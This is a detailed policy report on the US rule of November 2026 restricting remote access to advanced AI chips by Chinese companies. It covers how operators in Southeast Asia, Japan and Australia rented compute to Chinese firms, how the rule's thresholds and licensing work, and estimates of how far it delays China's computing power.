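A limit on the Chinese share of an operator's business affects large and small companies very differently. Oracle has so many American customers that it could rent 100,000 chips to Tencent and still be far below 49 percent. If Aolani rented 36,000 chips to ByteDance under a new contract, it would have to rent about 37,500 more to non-Chinese customers to stay under the limit. A Singapore cloud provider told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough customers outside China and the United States, and that strict enforcement would hurt its business.

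Officials could also pressure individual companies, as they reportedly did before Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease, or leave license applications undecided. When ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put H200s in their own data centers in Southeast Asia, BIS returned the applications without a decision, so the companies could apply again.

The applications became public on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing data. The data also showed that BIS had approved many sales to customers in China. President Trump had agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales there in return for a quarter of the revenue. The figures below come from Eastland and Ford's Bloomberg article *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* and from ChinaTalk.

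| Request | AI chips requested | AI chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| All sales to China by Nvidia and AMD | 3.4 million | Nearly 880,000 |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance and Alibaba, for their own data centers in Southeast Asia | 1.12 million | None |

An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so the 1.12 million chips would have almost doubled the computing power that Chinese companies were using abroad. BIS let Tencent buy 150,000 chips for use in China but did not give Alibaba or ByteDance permission to own H200s in Malaysia. It gave no public reason. The two companies could still rent H200s in Malaysia.

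### What the host countries' laws covered

The EAR is American law, so courts in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Japan did not have to enforce it. It affects a Malaysian operator mainly because the United States can prosecute the company or stop it from getting more chips. A rental would have broken local law only if it violated one of the host country's own rules.

Trade control laws in these countries mostly cover goods that cross a border. Singapore and Japan also control the transfer of certain technical information, such as the designs of sensitive equipment. In a rental, the chips enter the host country lawfully and stay there. The finished model does leave, but these control lists were written for weapons and goods with military uses, and did not include commercial language models.

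In July 2025, about ten days after the reports of the American draft on Malaysia and Thailand, Malaysia began to require a permit to export, tranship or send through the country any high-performance AI chip of American origin. Companies had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. A month earlier, the trade ministry had said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law.

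The permit rule let Malaysia act against smugglers without giving up its data center business. The operator that hosted the four Beijing engineers would have needed a permit to ship its servers to China, but it didn't need one to let the engineers load data from their hard drives and train a model in Malaysia.

The business had become very large by the time the United States acted against rentals. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Malaysia first responded to the November rule by asking Washington what the rule required. The investment minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would notify all 117 approved data center projects once it had an official answer (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions,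 probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). This suggests the government was prepared to help operators comply.

Singapore takes a similar approach through different laws. It enforces export controls that many countries have agreed on but says it has no duty to enforce a single country's controls. It prosecutes people who lie to suppliers or customs officers, as in the 2025 server fraud case. Prosecutors would have had no grounds to charge a Singapore company that told its supplier the truth and rented out servers in Johor.

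Indonesia and Thailand treated data centers mainly as investments they wanted to attract. Neither required operators to turn away Chinese customers, so Indosat could lease its Jakarta cluster to INF Tech as it would to any other foreign company. Japan had more reason to follow US policy because it was a close ally with strict export controls of its own, but those controls did not stop Datasection from selling time on chips in Osaka.

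### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

The Chinese government was trying to build a market for domestic chips from Huawei, Cambricon and others. In August 2025 it told Chinese companies to stop placing new orders for Nvidia's AI chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. It also barred Nvidia chips from government-funded data centers. That November, The Information reported that regulators had forbidden ByteDance to use Nvidia chips in any new data center in China. ByteDance had bought more Nvidia chips that year than any other Chinese company.

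These orders made foreign data centers more useful to Chinese developers. The leading models still depended on Nvidia chips for training, a manager at the Chinese cloud provider SuperCloud told Reuters (*Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips*, Business Day, 2025). A company that could not install new Nvidia chips in China could rent them in Malaysia for training and use domestic chips for inference.

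It is hard to say how much of the renting Beijing caused. Training abroad had been rising since the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, four months before Beijing's order. Large data centers also take a year or more to plan and build, so operators had probably started work before August 2025 on much of the capacity that opened in 2026. The renting began because of American restrictions, and Beijing's restrictions made it harder for companies to move the work back to China.

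After Trump offered to allow exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed. In January 2026 Beijing asked some companies to halt their orders, and The Information expected it to require purchases of domestic chips, according to RTÉ's *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*. By July Beijing was letting AI companies buy the H200 to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck", according to an analyst in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026).

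ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity for them. If the 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent were H200s, they would need about 210 megawatts, including power for cooling and other equipment.

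Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026. At about $23,500 per chip, that is roughly 100,000 chips. By ChinaTalk's estimate, those chips had less than a tenth of the computing power that Chinese companies were renting abroad. Nvidia then stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those BIS had approved.

Renting was the only lawful way for Chinese companies to get Blackwell chips. TechRadar reports that a "rack" of B300s cost about $600,000 abroad and $2.8 million in China in October 2026. Racks of 72 Blackwell chips cost more than $3 million abroad, so these prices are probably for eight-chip servers. At the price in Datasection's Sydney contract, eight B300s cost about $257,000 a year to rent, so $2.8 million would pay for almost 11 years.

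Chinese officials seem to have discouraged some foreign leases without banning them. In the clearest reported case, Guangdong officials visited Tencent before Oracle cancelled Tencent's lease. A general ban would have served the same industrial policy, but it would also have deprived developers of training capacity that Chinese chips could not yet replace. Beijing had already accepted that domestic supply was too small or too weak for training when it allowed H200 imports in July.

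## What does the US rule of November 2026 require?

Since 19 November 2026, operators outside the United States have needed a license to give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 758 H100s provide. Companies that sell chips or servers to those operators also need a license if they know about the Chinese customers. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires licenses for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, makes it harder for foreign foundries to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers, and formally repeals the Diffusion Rule.

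The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed this rule. (An executive order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in such documents.) *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, interprets the statement about authorship as a sign that agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

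### How renting out a chip can count as a transfer

Section 744.24, the new part of the EAR, regulates the chips themselves, because selling computing time is not obviously an export or a transfer. A company needs a license to ship chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with computing power above the limit.

An operator can also need a license long after the chips arrive. Suppose a Japanese operator buys 1,000 H100s and rents them to an Australian bank. A year later the bank leaves, and a developer in Shanghai wants to rent all the chips. BIS would treat renting to the developer as a "transfer (in-country)" because the use changes from a permitted one to a prohibited one, even though the chips stay in the same racks and keep the same owner. The operator would need a license even if it had bought the chips secondhand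 and had no part in exporting them, according to *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Sellers that ship chips without a license have to warn the buyer about this requirement.

WilmerHale reads the rule as applying to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it. In a colocation data center like DayOne's, that would usually be whoever supplied the servers, though the landlord might sometimes be responsible too.

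Section 744.24 covers the advanced chips and servers that BIS already controlled, plus related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory as a separate product. None of the EAR's usual license exceptions applies. The EAR normally exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but a company cannot use that exemption for a product, such as a server built with American chips, if it knows that someone will use it in a way the section restricts.

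BIS may not have the authority for all of this. In earlier advice quoted by WilmerHale, BIS said that providing computational capacity "would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rentals, but Congress has not passed the act. BIS has a stronger case when a seller ships chips to an operator, which is plainly an export, than when an operator merely changes customers.

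### Which data centers and customers count

Section 744.24 applies to data centers in every country except the United States, so a cluster in Osaka or Sydney needs a license on the same terms as one in Johor. It also covers data centers that American companies run abroad, so Oracle would need a license to rent Tencent 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia.

The restricted customers are the same companies from Macau and Country Group D:5 that the headquarters test already covered. That group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and has 22 members in all, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China.

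The rule covers computing power that an operator provides "to or for" these companies, directly or indirectly. Datasection sells to its large customer through NowNaw, a small Tokyo company. If that customer is Tencent, section 744.24 applies to the sale just as it would to a direct one.

BIS reads "for" very broadly, to include a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, takes part in training them or provides models to one. A French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Osaka and sells the use of its model to a bank in Shanghai could create a license requirement, although the bank never uses the chips directly. To rule out a license requirement, the operator in Osaka would have to ask the French developer about its customers.

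### How much is 12 million TPP?

A license is necessary when restricted companies have access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved, so the limit in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

The 758th H100 therefore takes an operator over the limit. The National Law Review did the same sum for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
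|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack with 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is low compared with earlier American proposals. The Diffusion Rule would have let a company import 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice the new limit. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers of more than 10 megawatts, but 758 H100s need only about 1.1 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment.

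A cluster of 757 H100s could still do the computing that trained DeepSeek's V3, though it would take a little under three times as long. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. Renting 757 H100s at the market rate of August 2026 would cost about $18.6 million a year.

TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental does not affect the total. A company would exceed the limit by renting 800 H100s for a weekend, but not by renting 700 for ten years. The Fujian college that sought access to more than 4,000 A100s would have been well over the limit, even though it could afford only a few hours.

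Operators cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several connected sites. BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which it defines as sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to restricted customers from the rest.

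Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the rule does not clearly settle whether an operator has to add together the computing power it rents to several small customers. For example, if two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same operator, each has access to 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. The plural "companies" in the rule's text suggests that the operator has to add these amounts together, and a cautious operator would.

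#### The limit applied to earlier deals

Almost every lease that journalists have described in detail would have needed a license under this limit.

| Deal | Hardware | Aggregate TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University's tender | 80 A100s | 0.4 million | 0.03 |
| USTC's request | 4,000 A100s | 20 million | 1.7 |
| Brisbane cluster | About 2,400 H100s | 38 million | 3.2 |
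| Hard-drive developer in Malaysia | 300 servers, if each held eight H100s | 38 million | 3.2 |
| INF Tech in Jakarta | 32 racks of 72 B200s | 83 million | 6.9 |
| Datasection, Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 180 million | 15 |
| Datasection, Sydney | 10,000 B300s | 540 million | 45 |
| Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance | 500 racks of 72 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| Tencent and Oracle, cancelled | 100,000 chips, if H100s or H200s | 1.6 billion | 132 |

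The calculation for ByteDance's racks is:

500 × 2,592,000 = 1,296,000,000

1,296,000,000 ÷ 12,000,000 = 108

Tsinghua's tender for ten servers would have fallen below the new section's limit. The university could have rented 30 times as many A100s before its supplier needed a license. USTC's request exceeded the limit, but the rule would have made little difference if its supplier used chips inside China.

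### What sellers have to find out

The EAR's broad definition of "knowledge" still applies, but the new rule also details what a seller must learn about the operator's customers.

To show it lacked knowledge, a seller must obtain information about the operator's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to The National Law Review, BIS included control as well as ownership to stop companies from avoiding the rule through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

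A company that sells servers to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, must now ask about Speedmatrix's customers as well as its owners in Singapore. If one of those customers is Apex, the seller must also find out who owns Apex, which is Alibaba. The Chinese developer that set up a company in Kuala Lumpur would have similar trouble, because a seller would have to trace that company's offshore parent.

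If an operator cannot or will not answer, BIS treats that as a red flag. Unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping, BIS presumes the seller knows that the data center serves restricted companies above the limit. This presumption would make it very difficult for an operator with anonymous customers, like Derek Aw in Brisbane, to buy chips without a license.

Operators may have to rewrite contracts to get this information. For example, a contract that lets a customer resell computing power may not require the customer to identify the buyers. BIS can also notify a company in writing that it needs a license for particular items or customers. The company can then no longer rely on its own reading of the facts.

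### What existing operators have to do by 17 February 2027

The rule has no general exemption for contracts signed before November 2026. A data center that was already supplying "significant" computing power to restricted companies has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license to continue. If it misses the deadline, it may face "future export restrictions".

BIS must have approved the operator's application by the deadline, not just received it. This could be difficult because the operator cannot control how quickly BIS decides, and the rule does not explain what happens if BIS has not decided in time. If BIS returned an application from Datasection without a decision, as it did with ByteDance's and Alibaba's, Datasection would have no license on 17 February.

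BIS also did not define "significant" in this provision. WilmerHale thinks the word probably means more than 12 million TPP, as in the main requirement. Lin reported that BIS issued guidance on 1 December, repeating the February deadline for some operators and saying it would review their requests case by case.

Case-by-case review means BIS has not committed to refusing most applications. But it has not published the factors it will consider, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), a law firm's commentary.

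The 90 days do not cover new business. An operator that takes on its first large Chinese customer after the rule's publication needs a license before it starts the service. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can go ahead under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

### Licenses for chips going to five countries

BIS now also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. It says these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement also applies to transfers within each country, so one Malaysian company needs a license to sell its H100 servers to another.

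BIS will consider national security, the strength of a country's export controls and how well its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to a law firm's summary in the National Law Review (2026). The Commerce Department can add more countries. It can also punish governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from their countries or requiring more licenses. This gives Malaysia a reason to watch rentals that its own law allows.

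Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need this license. Instead, their suppliers send BIS a monthly report listing the product, quantity, TPP, destination, date, companies involved and ultimate parents. This is close to the policy Commerce Secretary Lutnick described in June 2025, in which American companies would run AI data centers for allies.

The exclusion gives Oracle an advantage over Aolani. Oracle can bring 10,000 B200s into Johor without a license under the five-country requirement, while Aolani, with its Cayman Islands holding company, has to apply for one. But the exclusion does not extend to section 744.24, so Oracle needs a license, like any other company, once it rents more than 333 of those B200s to ByteDance.

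Japan and Australia are not among the five countries, so Datasection can import chips for Osaka and Sydney without a destination license unless its customers bring it under section 744.24. The United Arab Emirates, which BIS had covered since 2023, keeps easier terms. BIS presumes it will approve most applications for chips going there, and recipients it has already approved need no license.

### The exemption for recommendations

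BIS exempts computing power that an operator provides only for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok or suggests products in online shops. BIS thinks these systems do not pose the same threat to national security, but it still requires a report on the arrangement.

To qualify, a system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. It cannot generate new content. Software that ranks shoes for an online shop could qualify, but not if it also writes descriptions of them. ByteDance also could not use one cluster to recommend videos during the day and train its Doubao models at night.

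The exemption could matter a lot to ByteDance, which reportedly wanted much of its space at DayOne for video and online shopping. ByteDance might need to keep chips for recommendations apart from chips for other AI work, and prove to the operator that it had. The exemption does not remove the license requirement for new chips going to Malaysia or the other four countries.

### BIS's claim that some rentals already needed a license

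BIS also rejected the narrow reading of the headquarters test in section 744.23 of the EAR. In the preamble to the new rule, it wrote that the test "is not, and has never been" limited to chips sent to Chinese companies themselves, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports.

Under BIS's interpretation, chips were "for" a Chinese company if the company bought them, even indirectly, or if it was the exclusive or primary remote user of a data center's computing capacity. "Primary" means more than 50 percent. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

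The 50 percent test and the new limit can give different answers for the same rental.

| | Section 744.23, as BIS now reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 17 November 2023 | 19 November 2026 |
| What BIS measures | One Chinese customer's share of a data center's computing power | The amount of computing power that Chinese companies can use |
| Limit | 50 percent | 12 million TPP |
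| 500 H100s, all rented to one Chinese company | License needed | No license needed |
| 2,000 of a data center's 10,000 H100s rented to one Chinese company | No license needed | License needed |

So 12 million TPP is not a safe limit for an operator with a small cluster and a single Chinese customer. If BIS is right about the 2023 rule, a seller that knew about the customer needed a license for those 500 H100s. A data center that split its chips equally among three Chinese companies would seem to pass the 50 percent test, because no single company would use more than half.

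Several of the deals above look like violations on this reading, including Datasection's Sydney cluster and Aw's Brisbane servers, which each served a single customer. But a shipment is a violation only if the supplier knew about the Chinese customer when it shipped the chips, and Aw's suppliers may not have known. Datasection has said that the Commerce Department approved its use of the chips.

The 50 percent figure is very close to the one Nvidia used in the summer of 2026, when it told operators to sell at least 51 percent of their services outside China. Nvidia may have heard how BIS was reading the 2023 rule, though nobody has reported this. BIS applies its test to each data center, so an operator with one data center full of Chinese customers and another full of American ones could satisfy Nvidia and still fail BIS's test at the first site.

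#### Why lawyers were surprised

The National Law Review called BIS's reading "retroactive". BIS says it is only explaining what the 2023 text always meant, but its request for comments on rentals, its earlier advice on computing capacity and three years without enforcement all suggested otherwise.

In its guidance of 31 May 2026 on Chinese companies' subsidiaries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) also wrote that, until further notice, "bona fide operators of data centers" did not have to stop using their chips because of the guidance. This made the new position harder to predict, because an operator with a large Chinese customer could easily have taken it as permission to carry on. BIS can reply that the assurance covered only operators whose other activities complied with the EAR, and that operators with a primary Chinese user did not comply.

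The new rule gives some support to both sides. BIS calls section 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls", which fits its claim that the headquarters test already covered some rentals. But BIS also describes the data center restrictions as new. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) states that Chinese companies had been able to rent capacity abroad under the old rules.

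The words "for an entity" give especially little support for the 50 percent test. Nothing in the 2023 text indicated that a license would be required at 51 percent of a data center's capacity but not at 49 percent. BIS would therefore be most likely to win a case about a cluster like Sydney's, where the operator planned everything around one customer.

Companies now have to decide whether to report past deals. A voluntary report can reduce a penalty, but the company may be admitting to a violation that a court would not have found. Dechert expects companies to review their existing deployments first, because BIS says some were already subject to restrictions.

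### Data centers in Texas, finished models and other gaps

Under this rule, a Chinese company can still rent any number of chips inside the United States without a license, because those chips have never left the country. Tencent could lease 100,000 H200s from Oracle in Texas without a license, but it would need one for the same lease in Johor.

The rule also does not stop a Chinese developer from taking a finished model home. BIS repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, and section 744.24 restricts only the use of the chips. A developer that trains a model on 700 H100s in Malaysia can therefore download it to Shanghai, as the engineers with the hard drives in effect did. An operator can keep renting out clusters of that size without BIS's permission, provided no single Chinese company uses most of a data center's capacity.

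## Will the rule stop the renting?

By early December 2026 the rule had disrupted many planned rentals, but operators with existing Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to get a license. ChinaTalk estimates that the rule will delay the growth of China's most useful computing power by about six months. The estimate depends mainly on how many licenses BIS grants and how many Chinese customers find a way around the rule.

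### The first three weeks

The rule affected deliveries first. In late November, Dell, Supermicro and other server makers told customers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia was not letting them ship their orders, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The rule required licenses for most of these shipments rather than banning them, but operators did not yet know how to apply. One cloud executive described "sheer chaos in the region". It was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

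Bankers also stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani's planned cluster, and ByteDance might drop out of the deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. The credit would have covered about a fifth of the $2.5 billion of hardware Aolani expected to buy. A banker in Kuala Lumpur whose institution finances data centers and chip operators told Mustaffa that it had paused new deals and expected the industry to need three to six months to get more clarity.

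The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If all of this were three-year leases at the price in Datasection's Osaka contract, it would cover about 155,000 B200s:

$12,580,000,000 ÷ ($3.09 × 26,280 hours) ≈ 155,000

That is about 350,000 H100-equivalents, or almost 30 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate of what Chinese companies were renting in November. But the contracts may have had different terms, and some of the customers may not have beenChinese, since the halt in shipments affected everyone.

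A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity that operators in Southeast Asia had signed for "may not happen". Some of it might not have been built even without the rule, because operators had reserved electricity for customers they hadn't found yet. Lee Ting Han, the Johor official responsible for investment, expected some delays in the state but no widespread cancellations. He didn't know how much of Johor's computing capacity served companies that the rule restricts.

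#### Delays at Zhipu and Moonshot

Reuters reported on 26 November that the Chinese developer Zhipu was behind schedule with its GLM-5.5 model, which it had planned to release that month. One source said the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. According to Lin, a person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its foreign computing power.

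The rule probably did not cause Zhipu's original delay, because it took effect only a week before the report. Another possible cause is that American companies were making distillation harder. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorized distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that such measures affect some developers faster, because they interfere with refining existing models. He expects limits on remote access to matter more for the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

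Chinese developers were also short of chips before November. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after it launched Kimi K3 in July, and apologized in October for limiting usage again. In mid-November DeepSeek began to limit the length of documents its chatbot would read to free up chips for training, according to the Wall Street Journal's *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, reprinted in Hindustan Times. DeepSeek reportedly trains in China, so the rule probably didn't cause its shortage. Later delays at these companies will be hard to attribute to the rule alone.

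Before the rule, Moonshot was in talks with at least one European data center about renting clusters of 8,000 or more chips for inference, and it also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, which summarizes a CNBC report. Renting in Europe would avoid the separate license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and the other four countries, but not the rule itself, which applies in every country except the United States. A cluster of 8,000 B200s has an aggregate TPP of 288 million, 24 times the limit.

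### How ChinaTalk estimates the delay

ChinaTalk measures how long the rule delays China's computing power from reaching a given level. If Chinese companies would have reached some level in March without the rule but now reach it in June, the delay is three months. The model counts installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including chips rented abroad.

A simplified calculation shows how this measure works. Suppose China's computing power doubles every year and the rule removes a third of it, which is ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share in large clusters. Two-thirds would be left, and the time needed to grow back to the original level would be:

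12 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − ⅓)) = 7.0 months

If computing power doubled every six months instead, the delay would be only three and a half months. So the faster China can add chips from other sources, the less the rule matters.

ChinaTalk's model gives a larger effect than this simple sum. In the model, every 10 percentage points of rented computing power that the rule stops delays China's frontier computing power by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping all rentals would delay it by almost a year. The difference makes sense if renting would otherwise have grown faster than China's other sources of computing power. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, an opinion article in favor of the rule, Chris Miller wrote that remote access could have risen from a fifth of Chinese companies' AI computing power to a third in 2027.

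At that rate, a six-month delay means the rule stops a little over half of the rented computing power. ChinaTalk calls this share the rule's reach. Reach depends on how much of the renting the rule legally covers, how many licenses BIS approves and how much renting gets around it (leakage). Uncertainty about reach explains about half of the spread in the model's results.

ChinaTalk believes the rule covers nearly all of the large rentals ChinaTalk knows about. The share that BIS will refuse and the share that will leak are much harder to predict. The table below uses invented percentages to show how much each factor could matter. It multiplies the share covered by the share refused and the share that does not leak, then counts 1.1 months of delay for every 10 percentage points in the result.

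| Scenario | Covered by the rule | Approved by BIS | Leakage | Rentals stopped | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 95% | 20% | 25% | 57% | About 6 months |
| Broad recommender exemption | 65% | 20% | 25% | 39% | About 4 months |
| BIS approves half | 95% | 50% | 25% | 36% | About 4 months |
| Half leaks | 95% | 20% | 50% | 38% | About 4 months |
| All three problems | 65% | 50% | 50% | 16% | About 2 months |
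| Strict enforcement | 95% | 0% | 10% | 86% | About 9 months |

No single problem in the table removes most of the delay, but together they remove about two-thirds of it.

The model covers only computing power, not the quality of Chinese AI models. ChinaTalk expects the gap in capability to be narrower than the gap in computing power, because Chinese developers can learn from earlier work, distill American models or possibly steal them. They would still need chips to run models for large numbers of users.

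### ByteDance and the recommender exemption

Whether the rule stops the renting depends largely on how BIS treats ByteDance. Mustaffa reports that several industry and government sources estimate that ByteDance leases about 90 percent of Johor's computing capacity. The rule exempts computing power that companies use only for commercial recommender systems, and recommending videos is one of ByteDance's main businesses. On a ChinaTalk podcast, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said that a broad reading of the exemption could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through".

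The exemption is narrow as written, but someone has to check what the chips are used for. Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their customers' work, although they have the technical means to do so. Indonesia has asked its operators to find out what customers use computing power for, a principle it calls "Know Your Customer's Workload", according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026).

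Indonesia's reading shows how easily the exemption could expand. Its digital minister said most AI services the public uses, including recommender systems, fell outside the rule. But the public also uses chatbots, which the exemption does not cover.

ByteDance may not need the exemption at DayOne's sites. A source familiar with DayOne told Mustaffa that TikTok had less than 40 percent of the capacity DayOne's customers had booked, and used it for ordinary processors rather than AI chips. If that is right, the rule will stop less AI chip renting at these sites than ChinaTalk expects.

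### Splitting orders and hiding owners

A Chinese company could rent smaller clusters from several unrelated operators, each below the limit. The rule adds up computing power across linked data centers, but each operator knows only about its own customers. BIS would need information from many operators to notice that they were all serving the same company.

But splitting is a poor way to replace large leases. Replacing the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s would take almost 1,600 clusters of 757 each, and the clusters would be too far apart to train a large model efficiently. Split rentals are more useful for inference and small experiments, so the rule may change what Chinese companies do abroad more than how much computing power they rent there.

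Hidden ownership could let Chinese AI companies keep using larger clusters. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that the companies were exploring data centers in the United States and Europe through local entities with no obvious ties to China. The insiders considered this risky and thought it would be hard to find clusters big enough to train new models.

Sellers must now ask about an operator's customers, which makes concealment harder. But a false answer may still pass, particularly if the company giving it has local directors and a plausible business. Megaspeed looked like a Singapore company to anyone who checked its registered owners. ChinaTalk reports that it was once due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia from Bridge Data Centres, which owns one of the three main Johor sites.

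The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, so a Chinese company can rent there openly without violating it. ChinaTalk asks whether Chinese developers will now rent on a large scale in Virginia, though it expects the government to clarify this part of the rule. There is enough physical room, since SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast for Chinese leasing abroad in 2029, nearly 4 gigawatts, is 7 percent of the 56 gigawatts of data centers expected in the United States by the end of 2026. But chips were scarce, and officials had already persuaded Oracle to cancel a lease that no published rule clearly prohibited. A Chinese company would have good reason to expect officials to intervene in Virginia too.

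### Will BIS enforce it?

BIS expects the rule to add about a hundred license applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. The number is small, but reviewing each application could require tracing the owners of many customers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has assessed that checking hardware exports already strains BIS's resources, according to Tan.

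A staff shortage at BIS would make the rule stricter for operators that apply for a license, because reviews would be slower and they cannot start the new business until BIS decides. It would benefit operators that hide their customers and never apply if BIS had nobody to investigate them.

The government's will to enforce the rule is also uncertain. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms’ remote access to AI chips* reports that BIS distanced itself from the rule by attributing it to other agencies, which Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce Department official, called unprecedented. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive prompted the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If he is right, pressure to enforce it may weaken as the scandal fades.

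Testimony from Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, added to these doubts. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) describes the testimony, based on a congressional committee's summary. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for selling H200s to China in early 2026. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, and Teter presented their position to US agencies on a call that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the department, had asked him to join. Consulting an exporter about license conditions is normal, but in this case the customers facing the restrictions also proposed changes to them. It was not clear whether the department adopted any of the edits.

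Still, much of the rule's early effect did not require BIS to enforce anything. Nvidia stopped shipments and banks stopped lending because they did not want to risk violating the rule. An operator that depends on Nvidia for its next order has a strong reason to comply even if it thinks a fine is unlikely. That caution will probably last only while companies believe BIS might act. Banks and operators could stop believing that if BIS approved a few large leases to ByteDance or ignored an obvious violation.

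### Can Huawei replace the rented chips?

Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal article. Even if each matched an H100, Huawei would need more than a year and a half of production at that rate to replace the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent. Huawei's chips already have buyers in China, and demand far exceeds supply.

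American limits on chipmaking equipment are the main reason Huawei cannot make many more chips. The November rule may also reduce supply from other companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and South Korea's Samsung have begun to pause chip shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, ChinaTalk reports, citing the Financial Times. ChinaTalk's estimate of the delay leaves out this part of the rule, so the rule's effect on China's computing power could be larger than it estimates.

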